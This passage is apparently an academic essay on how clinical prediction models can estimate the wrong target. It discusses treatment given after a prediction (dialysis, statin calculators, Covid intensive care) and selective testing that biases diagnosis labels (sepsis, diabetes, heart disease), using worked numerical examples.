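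A survey that tests everyone in a sample therefore comes close to the target. Some error remains because some people refuse, tests are sometimes wrong, and a test can be more sensitive in some groups than in others. Most of this error is what Tal calls label bias, which better tests and better sampling can reduce.

Testing differs from treatment because a test usually reveals something that was already the case. A patient has a tumour or doesn't, whether or not anyone tests for it. Treatment changes the outcome, so no one can then observe what would have happened without it. Tal describes the diagnostic target as the diagnosis a patient would receive in a counterfactual world, which makes it sound more remote than it is. If the target is whether a patient has a disease now, a doctor can often bring that world about by ordering the test.

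Developers often lack direct labels because nobody paid for them. *Burying the Lead* (Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, 2025) examined ten published designs for clinical decision tools that read free text in health records. In three of the designs, the label did not match the clinical goal.

One tool was meant to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by a hospital's official criteria, but its labels came from past decisions that had not always followed those criteria. The developers could have relabelled the referrals by hand but judged the work too costly. Another tool was meant to detect depression early in cancer patients. Doctors underdiagnose depression in these patients, so those they had missed were labelled "no depression". Screening every patient in a study would have largely avoided this mislabelling.

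The third tool was meant to find the best treatment for lower back pain, but it learned to predict which treatment patients had been referred to. Its developers hoped that long-term studies of patients' outcomes would supply the right label. Such studies would show how patients fared under the treatment they received, but not whether another would have worked better. The developers would still need randomised comparisons or strong assumptions, and even then they would learn only which treatment works best on average for patients with given features.

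All three teams knew about the mismatch but continued, justifying the work by other goals such as faster processing or a technical comparison. This seems to be common practice. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), based on interviews with fifteen data scientists in healthcare and education, found that the data scientists build target variables by making do with data they already have.

### Is machine learning only meant to fit the actual world?

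Tal argues that even the labels in an ideal dataset are stand-ins for a latent variable, which nobody can observe directly, and that whether they are good stand-ins depends on what the decision maker wanted to know. One objection to his whole approach is that machine learning was never designed to predict counterfactual scenarios, so a model is accurate if the associations it has learned match those in the real world. Tal replies that this confuses the intended label with the target.

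*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) supports part of this reply by setting out when a test score justifies a wider claim. A low error on a large, independent test set justifies expecting a low error on similar data. Concluding that the model is useful in some application also requires showing that the error measure reflects what matters there.

Even when a test misstates how well models perform, it can still be a fair guide to which model is better. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, models scored about 11% to 14% worse on the new version, but their order stayed the same. In the invented hospital, however, the model with the higher AUC was the worse choice, because it ranked the patients wrongly for decisions about care.

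But Tal's reply relies too heavily on the idea of a latent variable. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) summarises work by Jacobs and Wallach, whom Tal cites, on qualities such as "toxicity" and "merit" that data can capture only through proxies. Death within 60 days, however, can be observed directly, and for a planner who wants to forecast deaths under current care, the label and the target are the same. If a hospitalised pneumonia patient had instead gone home and died there, somebody would have recorded that death too. The label differs from the target in that case because of the care the patient received, so a better measuring instrument would not help. The objector is therefore right about forecasts, but Tal's point holds wherever the decision maker is choosing between actions.

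Grote and Buchholz, in *Machine Learning in Public Health and the Prediction-Intervention Gap*, defend ordinary prediction on more practical grounds. They accept that policymakers need to know what would happen if they acted differently. But methods for estimating this often rely on the assumption that no unmeasured factor influenced both treatment and outcome, which is hard to believe in messy real-world settings. A predictive model, by contrast, may take only weeks to train. They argue that it can guide action if it still performs well when conditions change and if people can tell from it how and when to intervene.

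They give the example of a model that warns of circulatory failure in intensive care with an accuracy of up to 90%. When the predicted risk passes a threshold, an alarm sounds and a doctor who knows the treatment options decides what to do. This is a favourable case because the alarm brings a doctor to the bedside. A low predicted risk would be a poor reason for the doctor to stay away, as in the pneumonia case.

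Zezulka and Genin answer in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (2025) that researchers now have methods for estimating what would happen under each option, including for individuals. They acknowledge that these methods also depend on assumptions that must be defended in each case. They accept that forecasts are sometimes good enough, and do not settle how often relying on forecasts does harm.

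### What "all else equal" holds fixed

Tal's target is a prognosis with "all other things being equal", a phrase with more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* distinguishes comparative clauses, which keep other factors the same, from exclusive ones, which require interfering factors to be absent. It also distinguishes definite clauses, which list the factors, from indefinite ones, which do not.

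The definition of the second, the unit of time, is exclusive because it requires an atom free of disturbance. The medical counterpart would be a patient who receives no treatment. But Tal's pneumonia target is comparative, because it requires that all patients receive the same quality of care, whatever that quality is. His comparison with clocks obscures this difference, since care could be equal at many levels while an atom can be undisturbed in only one way.

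The choice of level can reverse a ranking. The risks of death below are invented.

| Patient | No treatment | Usual care | Ideal care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe but treatable infection | 30% | 8% | 2% |
| Advanced heart failure | 20% | 15% | 12% |

The patient with the infection is at higher risk than the patient with heart failure if neither is treated, but at lower risk if both receive usual or ideal care. A doctor who can treat only one of them needs at least two risk estimates for each patient to see who would benefit more. Usual care lowers the risk by 22 percentage points for the patient with the infection and by only 5 for the patient with heart failure.

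Zezulka and Genin agree with Tal about what went wrong in the pneumonia case, but they write in a footnote that his suggestion "misfires", because a decision about admission requires predicting the outcome under outpatient care rather than ideal care.

This criticism is slightly unfair to Tal, who asks for the "same quality of care" in the pneumonia case and mentions ideal care only in the quotation about futility. But his description does leave a gap, because equal care in hospital would meet it.

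They instead propose choosing what to hold fixed based on the decision being made. If the options are home and hospital, the model should estimate the outcome under each. They also show that a statement of risk is ambiguous on its own. "This patient is high risk" could mean that the risk is high unless the doctor intervenes, high whatever the doctor does, or high if everyone proceeds as usual. The first is a reason to act and the second may be a reason not to, but an ordinary model estimates only the third.

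Defining the target in terms of the available options also makes it easier to estimate, because some patients have usually received each option. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that statistical methods struggle with interventions nobody has tried, so their approach is less useful for learning about ideal care.

It also matters which patients the equal conditions should cover. Tal writes that it would make little sense to allocate resources to children with asthma according to the diagnosis they would have received as adults, because the diagnostic criteria and treatment options for children and adults are too different.

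The same problem arises among adults. Doctors give lower doses of many drugs to patients with weak kidneys, and giving everyone the same dose would harm some patients. A sensible definition of "the same treatment" is therefore often the same rule, such as "adjust the dose to kidney function", so care varies with the patient. Such a rule departs from Tal's diagram, in which patients' features do not influence their care.

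But if applying the same rule to every patient counts as equal care, then so does sending pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care and the rest to an ordinary ward. If the invented hospital followed this rule strictly, 6% of asthma patients would die, compared with 12% of the others, so asthma patients really would be at lower risk under it. These figures would help someone forecast deaths in a hospital that follows the rule, but they wouldn't help a doctor decide whether asthma patients need intensive care.

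Statistical methods can't determine which conditions to hold equal. Tal points out that patients, doctors, administrators, insurers and policymakers may each specify the same target differently, and he recommends consulting them about what the prediction is for. An insurer might want to know a patient's risk under the care its policy covers, while the patient might want to know her risk under the best care she could travel to.

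## How treatment given after the prediction distorts a prognosis

Treatment can also start after the prediction. A patient given a ten-year prognosis may start a drug or have an operation years later. Nobody knows at the outset who will receive these treatments, so developers can't use them as features, but they still affect the outcomes that become labels. In 2020, van Geloven and colleagues showed that "the patient's risk" can then mean four different things. They adapted these meanings from a guideline for clinical trials, where participants may also start an additional treatment partway through.

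### Four meanings of "the patient's risk"

Let T be the time from the prediction to the event, such as death, and V the time from the prediction to the start of treatment. Let X be the features known at the time of the prediction, and h the time horizon, such as ten years.

The risk ignoring treatment counts every event before the horizon, whether or not treatment has started:

P(T ≤ h | X)

It is the analysis that ignores treatment. Some of the patients do receive it, and if it works, their better outcomes lower the figure.

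The risk of event or treatment counts whichever happens first:

P(min(T, V) ≤ h | X)

Researchers count a treatment as part of the outcome when needing it is a bad sign. Heart studies, for example, may count operations to reopen a blocked artery as well as heart attacks, because such an operation probably prevented a heart attack.

The risk of the event before treatment leaves out events that happen once treatment has started:

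P(T ≤ h and T < V | X)

A patient's chance of dying while on the waiting list for a liver is a risk of this kind.

The untreated risk is the probability of the event if treatment never starts:

P(T(v = ∞) ≤ h | X)

T(v = ∞) is a potential outcome, the time when the event would happen if the patient never started treatment. A couple's chance of conceiving without IVF is an example of an untreated risk. Of the four risks, only the untreated risk is counterfactual, because it covers the time after patients started treatment as if they had not started it.

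### Four answers for one dialysis patient

The Dutch dialysis study shows how much the four risks can differ. The patients started dialysis between 1997 and 2007, and the researchers followed them until early 2015. By then 1,470 had died, 248 of them after a transplant. The original study had stopped following patients at transplantation, so the researchers linked its data to a national registry to find those 248 deaths. They needed them to estimate the risk ignoring treatment.

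For a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, they estimated these ten-year risks:

| What the patient might ask | Risk | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How likely am I to die if nobody gets a transplant? | Untreated risk | 59–62% |
| How likely am I to die, given that I may get one? | Risk ignoring treatment | 43% |
| How likely am I to die before I get one? | Risk of the event before treatment | 34% |
| How likely am I to die or get one? | Risk of event or treatment | 95% |

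The last figure means that 5% of such patients would still be alive without a transplant after ten years.

Of 100 such patients, 34 die within ten years without receiving a transplant, 61 receive one, and about 5 are still alive without one at the end of the period. About 9 of the 61 die after their transplant but within the ten years, which brings total deaths to 43. The 5 and the 9 are approximate because they were calculated by subtraction, and the researchers fitted a separate model for each risk.

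The untreated risk depends on what would have happened to the 61 transplanted patients if transplants had not existed. The 34 who died without a transplant would still have died, and the 5 who survived without one would still have survived. The untreated risk is therefore 34% if none of the 61 would have died within ten years, and 95% if all of them would have. The records alone are compatible with anything in between. An estimate of 59% to 62% implies that 25 to 28 of the 61 would have died, which depends on assumptions about how transplanted patients compare with those who stayed on dialysis.

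The researchers estimated the untreated risk in four ways. Two methods ended each patient's follow-up at transplantation. The other two kept the later follow-up, modelled the effect of a transplant, and then predicted outcomes with that effect removed. In each pair, one method adjusted for other illnesses, body mass index and blood calcium, which the study had measured every six months. The close agreement between the four estimates suggests that the choice of method mattered little, but it does not rule out bias from factors that all four left out. If transplant teams chose fitter patients in ways these measurements missed, all four estimates are too high.

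The risk of death or a transplant was very similar for a 70-year-old and a 50-year-old, because younger patients die less often but receive more transplants. Anyone who used this combined risk to measure how ill patients were would conclude that age hardly matters.

### Which risk can guide a decision to treat

A doctor deciding whether to start a treatment needs both the untreated risk and the risk if treatment starts. The other three risks all depend on how often and how soon doctors treated similar patients in the past. If a hospital stopped giving 50-year-olds transplants because their risk was only 43%, their death rate would rise towards 60%.

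The predictions would also be wrong if a hospital transplanted patients sooner than the Dutch hospitals had. Fewer patients would die while waiting, so the 34% would be too high, and more would receive a transplant within ten years, so the 95% would be too low.

The risk of event or treatment is an especially poor guide to who needs treatment, because it is high for patients whom doctors already tended to treat. Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues (2022), in *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, estimated all four risks for 22,251 Covid-19 patients in Dutch hospitals, with intensive care as the treatment. The risk of death or intensive care made patients under 70 look worse off, and older patients better off, than the other three measures did, because younger patients were likely to go to intensive care but unlikely to die. A hospital that allocated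 intensive care beds by this measure would largely repeat its earlier choices.

The untreated risk does not depend on past treatment policy, but it assumes that the patient never starts treatment, which is often unrealistic. A patient who declines a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) today can start one after the next check-up, and British patients are meant to have their heart risk assessed every five years. The choice is then between starting now and perhaps starting later. A ten-year untreated risk exaggerates the danger of waiting because it assumes that the patient will go without the drug for all ten years. Van Geloven and colleagues note that researchers could instead estimate the risk if treatment starts after a set delay.

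Developers need to do this only for the treatments that the model will guide. Pajouheshnia, Damen and colleagues (2017), in *Treatment use in prognostic model research*, call these "guided" treatments and all others "background" treatments. In a model for allocating kidney transplants, dialysis is a background treatment, because patients will receive it whatever the model predicts. Developers can count it as part of normal care, although the model may need recalibrating where dialysis is less common or works less well.

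### Removing treated patients or ending their follow-up

Removing the treated patients from the data would overstate the risk of death without treatment. Among the 100 dialysis patients, it would leave 39, of whom 34 died, a death rate of 87%, which is far above even the estimated untreated risk. Patients must stay alive to reach a transplant, so those who die early remain in the data while many who live longer are removed. Doctors also couldn't use a model built from the remaining patients, because nobody knows on the first day of dialysis which patients will never receive a transplant.

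Many developers exclude only patients already on treatment at the start. This avoids selecting patients by what happens to them later. However, Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2021) point out in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* that it does not account for patients who start treatment afterwards.

A third approach ends each patient's follow-up when treatment starts, which statisticians call censoring. Standard survival methods assume that censored patients would have had the same risk without treatment as the patients who remain. Suppose that half of 100 patients are fit, with an untreated risk of 20%, and half are frail, with a risk of 60%, so the average is 40%. If surgeons transplant all the fit patients in the first week, only the frail remain, and a model that does not include fitness will estimate the untreated risk at 60%. With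 a preventive drug, doctors may instead treat all the frail patients, and the same model will estimate it at 20%.

Censoring works if treatment decisions depended only on features that the prediction model includes. Van Geloven and colleagues consider this implausible in most of healthcare, because doctors respond to how a patient's condition changes. Developers cannot test the assumption from the data, so they have to ask the people who made the decisions. Weighting methods can adjust for changes in condition, but only recorded ones.

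Missing measurements can hide a treatment's benefit, as in the Dutch Covid data. For a 75-year-old man with two other medical conditions, Prosepe and colleagues estimated a 40% risk of death within 28 days under current care and a 39% risk if nobody went to intensive care. Taken literally, these estimates mean that intensive care made matters slightly worse. The researchers attribute this mainly to the lack of data on breathing rate and blood oxygen. Patients in intensive care were sicker in ways the model could not adjust for without those measurements. The problem remained even though the researchers kept the follow-up after admission to intensive care, rather than censoring it, and modelled the effect of that care.

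### Statins and heart-risk calculators

Doctors use heart-risk calculators to decide whom to offer statins. British guidelines recommend considering one when the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease reaches 10%. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, note that doctors who use a calculator this way are treating its output as the patient's risk without a statin. But many people in the data used to build the calculator started statins after the date from which it predicts and before any heart attack or stroke, which is called treatment drop-in. If statins prevented some of those events, the calculator underestimates the untreated risk. A man whose untreated risk is 10.5% might get a prediction of 9.8%, and his doctor might not offer him the drug.

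The British calculator QRISK3 has this problem. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, built it from the records of 7.89 million people. They excluded anyone already taking statins but kept following people who started them later, so QRISK3 does not adjust its risk estimates for later statin treatment. They acknowledge that excluding existing statin users tends to lower the event rate, because doctors prescribe statins to people at high risk. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*, developed a proposed successor, QR4. They added predictors such as chronic lung disease and accounted for deaths from other causes, but they too followed people past the start of statin treatment.

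The size of the distortion depends on how well the treatment works and how many people start it. Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, studied 1.68 million people in England, about 14% of whom started statins during follow-up. They built one model that ignored these statins and another that assumed, from trial results, that a person's risk fell by 25% from the first prescription. For 65-year-old men, the average ten-year risk was 17.3% in the first model and 18.5% in the second. For women of the same age, the figures were 9.9% and 10.4%.

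The gap is much smaller than in the dialysis study because the size of the drug's effect limits it. If a drug lowers risk by a quarter, a prediction that ignores it underestimates the untreated risk by at most about a quarter, and by that much only if everyone takes the drug throughout. The gap for 65-year-old men is about the size expected if statins had covered a quarter of the period at risk.

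Xu and colleagues conclude that the correction would change few treatment decisions. It raised the share of men above the 10% threshold from 55.6% to 57.1%, and of women from 33.5% to 34.8%. Most people in their sixties, for whom the correction was largest, were already above the threshold because of their age. But the correction can change the decision for people just below it. Among 60-year-old men with a known ten-year outcome, the standard model put 451 below 10%, and the correction moved 117 of them above it. These results depend on the assumed 25%, which the researchers applied to everyone who received a prescription, whether or not they kept taking the drug.

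The 2026 US cholesterol guideline recommends PREVENT, a newer calculator that the American Heart Association introduced in 2023. According to *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, its inputs include whether the patient is taking a statin or blood pressure medication at the time of the prediction. This information can't show whether the patient will start either treatment later.

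Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, tested PREVENT on 193,885 Californians who had not recently taken statins. Nearly half filled at least one statin prescription over the next ten years. Among people whose predicted risk was between 7.5% and 10%, the average prediction was 8.6%, and 8.1% had a heart attack or stroke or died of coronary disease. Within this group, the rate was 13.5% among those who never started a statin and 6.1% among those who did. Lee and colleagues conclude that PREVENT underestimates the risk without statins, and that the older Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE) estimate it more closely.

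A risk estimate that ignores later treatment should fit well in the whole group, as PREVENT does. The 13.5% for people who never started a statin is not the untreated risk either, because the researchers defined that group by what people did after the prediction. Someone who had a heart attack in the first year had little time to start a statin beforehand, and so usually counted as never having started one.

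Even a pill with no effect would produce such a gap. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with a ten-year heart attack risk of 10%, 50 have a heart attack in the first five years. Half of the other 950 then start the pill, and 25 people in each half have a heart attack in the next five years. Heart attacks therefore occur in 25 of the 475 people who started the pill (5.3%) and 75 of the 525 who never started it (14.3%), because the second group includes the 50 people who had early heart attacks.

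The trial evidence gives a rough upper limit for the untreated risk. If statins lower risk by 25%, and everyone in PREVENT's 7.5% to 10% band had taken them from the first day, the untreated risk would be 8.1% divided by 0.75, or 10.8%. Many people in the band never took them, so the true figure is probably lower. PREVENT's 8.6% may therefore be too low, but by much less than the 13.5% suggests. The same calculation suggests that the PCE's predictions were too high. In its own 7.5% to 10% band, it predicted 8.7% on average and 4.5% of people had an event, so the untreated risk would be no more than 6%. If statins have a larger effect, both limits would be higher.

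*Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in* relies on a similar comparison. In records of nearly three million British patients, 5.7% of whom started statins during follow-up, a model that ignored the drug underestimated risk among those who did not start it, while a model that adjusted for statins was right on average. These patients were also selected by whether they were later treated, so the result gives only limited support for the adjustment.

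The 2026 guideline also changed the risk thresholds. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* applied the old and new rules to 6,098 adults and found that the share with a statin recommendation fell from 55.2% to 50.4%. A lower threshold can make up for a calculator that understates untreated risk only if the understatement is proportionally the same for everyone. It will vary if doctors are quicker to prescribe statins to some kinds of patients than to others.

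Predictions repeated after a patient starts treatment can also count part of the treatment's benefit twice. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a patient whose systolic blood pressure falls from 140 to 130 after starting medication. If the calculator already subtracts the medication's full benefit, as measured in trials, then entering the new blood pressure subtracts part of that benefit again. One of the solutions they propose is to keep using the blood pressure from before treatment, which assumes that it would not have changed without treatment.

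### What published models say about treatment

Developers have rarely stated which of the four risks their models estimate. Pajouheshnia and colleagues reviewed 302 articles on cardiovascular prediction, published up to June 2013. Of these, 30% did not mention treatment, and only three reported treatment drop-in. None of the 124 articles that presented a new model accounted for changes in treatment during follow-up. The share of articles that gave some information about treatment did rise, from 56% of those published up to 2008 to 83% of later ones.

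Van Geloven and colleagues describe an earlier review that found 16 models of death on dialysis, and these were no clearer. Five ended follow-up at transplantation, which implies they were meant to estimate the risk of death without a transplant, but none of the five articles explained this or discussed the assumption it requires. Three models counted deaths after transplantation, and three excluded patients who later received a transplant. The articles on the other five did not report how the models handled transplants, so readers can't tell what those predictions mean.

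Prosepe and colleagues compared the stated purpose of 33 early Covid-19 models with the risk each one estimated. In 21 cases, the developers recommended the model for treatment decisions but had not used a method suited to that purpose. Twelve of those 21 articles did not mention treatment after the prediction. For seven other models, the developers did not make clear which risk they meant. In the remaining five, the estimated risk matched the stated purpose, which was to predict a combination of event and treatment. None of the 33 models estimated the untreated risk. The older reviews suggest that the developers' haste at the start of the pandemic was not the main cause of these problems.

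### Models that generate future health records

Some newer models generate a patient's whole future record instead of predicting a single risk. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) describes several. Foresight represents a patient's history as a sequence of medical concepts taken from clinical notes, and ETHOS turns health records into a sequence of tokens, much as a language model does with text. CoMET models medical events and performs better with scale, and Delphi-2M covers more than 1,000 diseases. Such a model can simulate many continuations of a patient's record, and the share that include a given event is an estimate of that event's risk.

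These models learn what tends to happen under the care that patients in the data received. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) makes this point about models of patient records in general, and adds that including past treatments in a patient's history does not turn a forecast into an estimate of what a treatment would do. The review of world models describes Delphi-2M as modelling the "natural history" of disease, which in medicine often means its course without treatment. But the records show the course of disease in people who were mostly receiving care.

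How someone counts the simulated futures determines which of the four risks such a model yields. Suppose a model had learned the Dutch dialysis data well and produced 1,000 futures for a 50-year-old patient. About 430 would include death within ten years, which gives the risk ignoring treatment. If the model also generated transplants, about 340 futures would include death before a transplant, and about 950 would include death or a transplant.

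The untreated risk is harder to estimate. Discarding every simulated future with a transplant would leave about 390, of which 340 end in death, repeating the mistake that gave 87%. It is better to prevent the model from generating transplants as it continues each record. At each step, the model would then draw on patients with similar records who had not received a transplant. This gives the right answer only if the records contain everything that influenced both who received a transplant and who survived. If surgeons passed over frail patients and nobody recorded the frailty, the simulated patients would die too often.

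*Intervention-Conditioned Counterfactual Human Digital Twin Generator* (2026) describes a model designed for this purpose. It generates a patient's future visits one by one under a chosen sequence of treatments, so its target can be the untreated risk or the risk under any other plan. The paper states that this requires assuming consistency, positivity and a version of exchangeability that holds at every visit. Positivity is easy to overlook because the model can generate a detailed untreated future even if no similar patient ever went without the treatment, and no patient's record would then support it.

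## How selective testing distorts a diagnosis model

Because recorded diagnoses depend on testing, a diagnosis model has no reliable labels for untested patients. Let S = 1 if someone tested a patient and S = 0 if not. The probability that a patient with features X has the disease is a blend of two groups:

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(S = 1 | X) × P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1) + P(S = 0 | X) × P(Y = 1 | X, S = 0)

Hospital records supply everything on the right-hand side except the last factor, the disease rate among untested patients. Developers usually deal with this gap by leaving those patients out or counting them as healthy.

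### Leaving untested patients out or counting them as healthy

A model trained only on tested patients learns P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1), the risk among the tested. This is usually too high for untested patients, because doctors test the patients who worry them. If developers count untested patients as healthy, the model learns P(S = 1 | X) × P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1), the probability that a patient gets a test and the test is positive. This is too low wherever doctors miss cases, and it rises and falls with how readily doctors test.

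In the invented example below, two groups have the same disease rate, but doctors test people in group B only when their symptoms are severe.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Patients tested | 300 | 100 |
| Cases found | 80 | 40 |
| Risk if developers leave out the untested | 27% | 40% |
| Risk if developers count the untested as healthy | 8% | 4% |

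The true risk is 10% in both groups, but group B appears to have a higher risk than group A under one convention and half of group A's risk under the other.

Developers often count untested patients as healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, give the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many sepsis models take their labels from definitions based on laboratory tests, so a patient without those tests is labelled negative. Developers defend the practice by arguing that a model trained only on tested patients may apply only to that small fraction. Reading every patient's chart instead would cost too much.

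*Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* points out that health records document the diseases patients have but not the ones they lack. A missing diagnosis therefore does not show that a patient is free of the disease, so some statistical methods treat patients without a recorded diagnosis as unlabelled.

### From verification bias to selective labels

Researchers who evaluate medical tests have known about this problem for decades and call it verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) cites a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on estimating a test's accuracy when only selected patients go on to the definitive test.

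Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a cancer. A cheap test is positive for 70 of them and for 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) is 70%. Doctors biopsy all 160 patients with a positive result and a tenth of the other 840, and find three more cancers. Among the biopsied patients, the cheap test detected 70 of 73 cancers, so its sensitivity appears to be 96%. It also appears to correctly clear 47% of healthy patients, when the true figure is 90%.

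If doctors chose that tenth at random, an analyst can count each of the three extra cancers ten times and get the true sensitivity of 70%. But doctors rarely choose at random. If they had used other clues to find 15 of the 30 missed cancers, the same correction would count 150 missed cancers and give a sensitivity of 32%.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) brought the issue into machine learning with an example from the courts. We learn whether a defendant returns for a court date only if the judge grants bail. Anyone comparing an algorithm with the judge therefore has outcomes only for released defendants, who are not a random sample. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the core of the problem as evaluating a new system on data collected under the decisions it is meant to improve.

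Standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), they can fail even when the data include everything that influenced the decisions. This can happen when doctors never test a certain kind of patient, which violates positivity.

### When doctors test one group less than another

Chang and colleagues use "disparate censorship" for any difference in testing rates between groups. If G is the patient's group, it occurs when

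P(S = 1 | G = 0) ≠ P(S = 1 | G = 1)

Undertesting is a difference between patients at the same risk. Group 1 is undertested relative to group 0 if

∫ max(0, P(S = 1 | G = 0, r) − P(S = 1 | G = 1, r)) dr > 0

where r is the risk of disease given the patient's features. The integral adds up the shortfall at every level of risk where group 1 gets fewer tests, and ignores the levels where it gets more.

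A hospital can have undertesting without disparate censorship. Suppose doctors test 30% of each group. In the first group, 30% of patients are at high risk, and doctors test all of them. In the second, 60% are at high risk, and doctors test half of them. The testing rates are equal, but high-risk patients in the second group are half as likely to get a test. Conversely, testing rates may differ only because the groups differ in risk.

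Chang and colleagues simulated two equally large groups of patients and gave each patient ten features. A patient had the disease if a score computed from the features reached 5. Simulated doctors tested everyone whose score passed a threshold, plus a small fraction of the rest. The researchers counted untested patients as healthy and trained one model on the resulting labels and another on the patients' true status. They evaluated both models against the true status.

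In one experiment, the groups differed in how common high scores were. The researchers kept the testing threshold at 5 for the lower-risk group, so doctors missed nobody there. Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 for the higher-risk group widened the gap between the model's AUC in the two groups. When the researchers undertested the lower-risk group instead, the gap never exceeded 0.01, even though doctors were missing almost all of that group's cases. Most of the ill patients were in the fully tested group, and the model did not use group membership as a feature, so it could learn the signs of disease from that group and apply them to the other.

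That transfer depends on the disease having the same signs in both groups. Chang and colleagues note that heart attacks may present differently in women and men. In another experiment, they changed how eight of the ten features related to disease in one group but used the same testing rule for both. The model's AUC was 0.98 in the group that the rule suited. In the other group, it was 0.96 when the signs differed slightly and 0.85 when they differed more. So doctors who apply the same criteria to everyone can still produce worse labels for one group.

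The theory behind the simulation predicts no performance gap between otherwise identical groups, but this holds only with enough data. When one of two identical groups faced the strictest testing threshold, the AUC was 0.83 in that group and 0.98 in the other, probably because so few of the undertested group's cases had a positive label. The theory also assumes perfectly accurate tests and doctors who apply a sharp threshold, assumptions that Chang and colleagues expect to hold only partly in practice.

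They looked for disparate censorship in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of records from a Boston hospital. They compared how often patients received nine common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays, in 337,630 admissions of white patients and 80,293 admissions of Black patients. The rates differed significantly for seven of the tests, and Black patients had the lower rate for all seven. The comparison did not adjust for how ill the patients were, so it establishes disparate censorship but not undertesting.

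### Diabetes models trained on doctors' diagnoses

Diabetes allows a direct check, because a large American health survey asks people whether a doctor has ever told them they have diabetes and also tests their blood. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, used this survey's data on about 18,000 adults. They trained a model to predict a doctor's diagnosis from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity, then compared its predictions with a fuller label that counted people as diabetic if either the blood test or a doctor's diagnosis indicated it.

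The model underestimated risk in every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. A second model, trained with the same features but on the fuller label, was well calibrated across the groups. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that unequal access to care is part of the reason, since Black patients see primary care doctors less often than white patients with similar health.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) compares insured and uninsured people in the same survey. It cites an estimate that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. Models trained on diagnoses again underestimated everyone's risk, especially that of the uninsured.

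Adding insurance status as a feature made the predictions worse, although another relevant feature should ordinarily help. The model learned that uninsured people have fewer diagnoses, so it predicted lower risk for them.

The two percentages can reverse a ranking. Suppose 10% of insured and 10% of uninsured people have diabetes.

| | Insured | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| People with diabetes | 10% | 10% |
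| People with a diagnosis | 8.4% | 7.1% |
| Undetected diabetes among people without a diagnosis | 1.7% | 3.1% |

A model trained on diabetes diagnoses would rate uninsured people as lower risk than insured people (7.1% against 8.4%). But screening is for people without a diagnosis, and among them the uninsured are nearly twice as likely to have diabetes that a test would detect.

The error can also push people below the threshold for screening. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite research suggesting that patients typically benefit from screening if their risk of diabetes is above 1.5%. Suppose each group's share of undiagnosed cases is the same at every level of risk. For people with a true risk of 2%, a model trained on diagnoses would predict 1.7% if they were insured and 1.4% if they were not, so only the insured would be offered screening.

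Most people's risk is not close to the screening threshold, so a badly calibrated model may still lead to the right decision for them. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues compared diabetes models with and without race as a feature, both trained on the fuller label. The model without race was badly miscalibrated, yet both models gave the same screening recommendation for 94% of people. By a simple measure of costs and benefits, using race improved the overall result by only 0.2%. The miscalibration came from a missing feature rather than a faulty label, but the result is still a reason not to infer the size of the harm from calibration alone.

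Poor access to care can weaken a model's features as well as its labels, because patients who see doctors less often have less complete records. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (2024) tested a model that predicted new diabetes diagnoses over two years for 52,046 people in an American research programme. The model identified 66.4% of new cases among people with standard access to care, 58.2% among those who had trouble affording care and 57.0% among those who had delayed it. Only 0.6% of participants, or roughly 300 people, had a new diabetes diagnosis recorded, so these differences are based on few cases. The percentages also leave out people with undiagnosed diabetes, who were probably more common in the two groups with poorer access.

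### Diseases that the model's input cannot show

In the diabetes example, the model's predictions were too low but still somewhat related to risk. Schubert and colleagues describe a worse failure, in which selective testing causes a model to rank higher-risk patients below lower-risk ones. This can happen when a label includes both cases that can be detected from the model's input and cases that can't.

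The paper's example is acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart muscle. Doctors look for it with an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. Some heart attacks produce a characteristic pattern on the ECG, but unstable angina, in which the heart is short of blood but has no detectable muscle damage, can occur with a normal ECG. Doctors confirm a diagnosis by catheterisation, in which they pass a thin tube into the heart's arteries, and they do this only for selected patients.

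Let Y_U be 1 if a patient has the form of the disease that the ECG can't show, and let π be the share of all patients who have it. Among patients with the same ECG, let a be the share tested of those who have this form and b the share tested of those who don't. By Bayes' rule, the odds of having it among tested patients are

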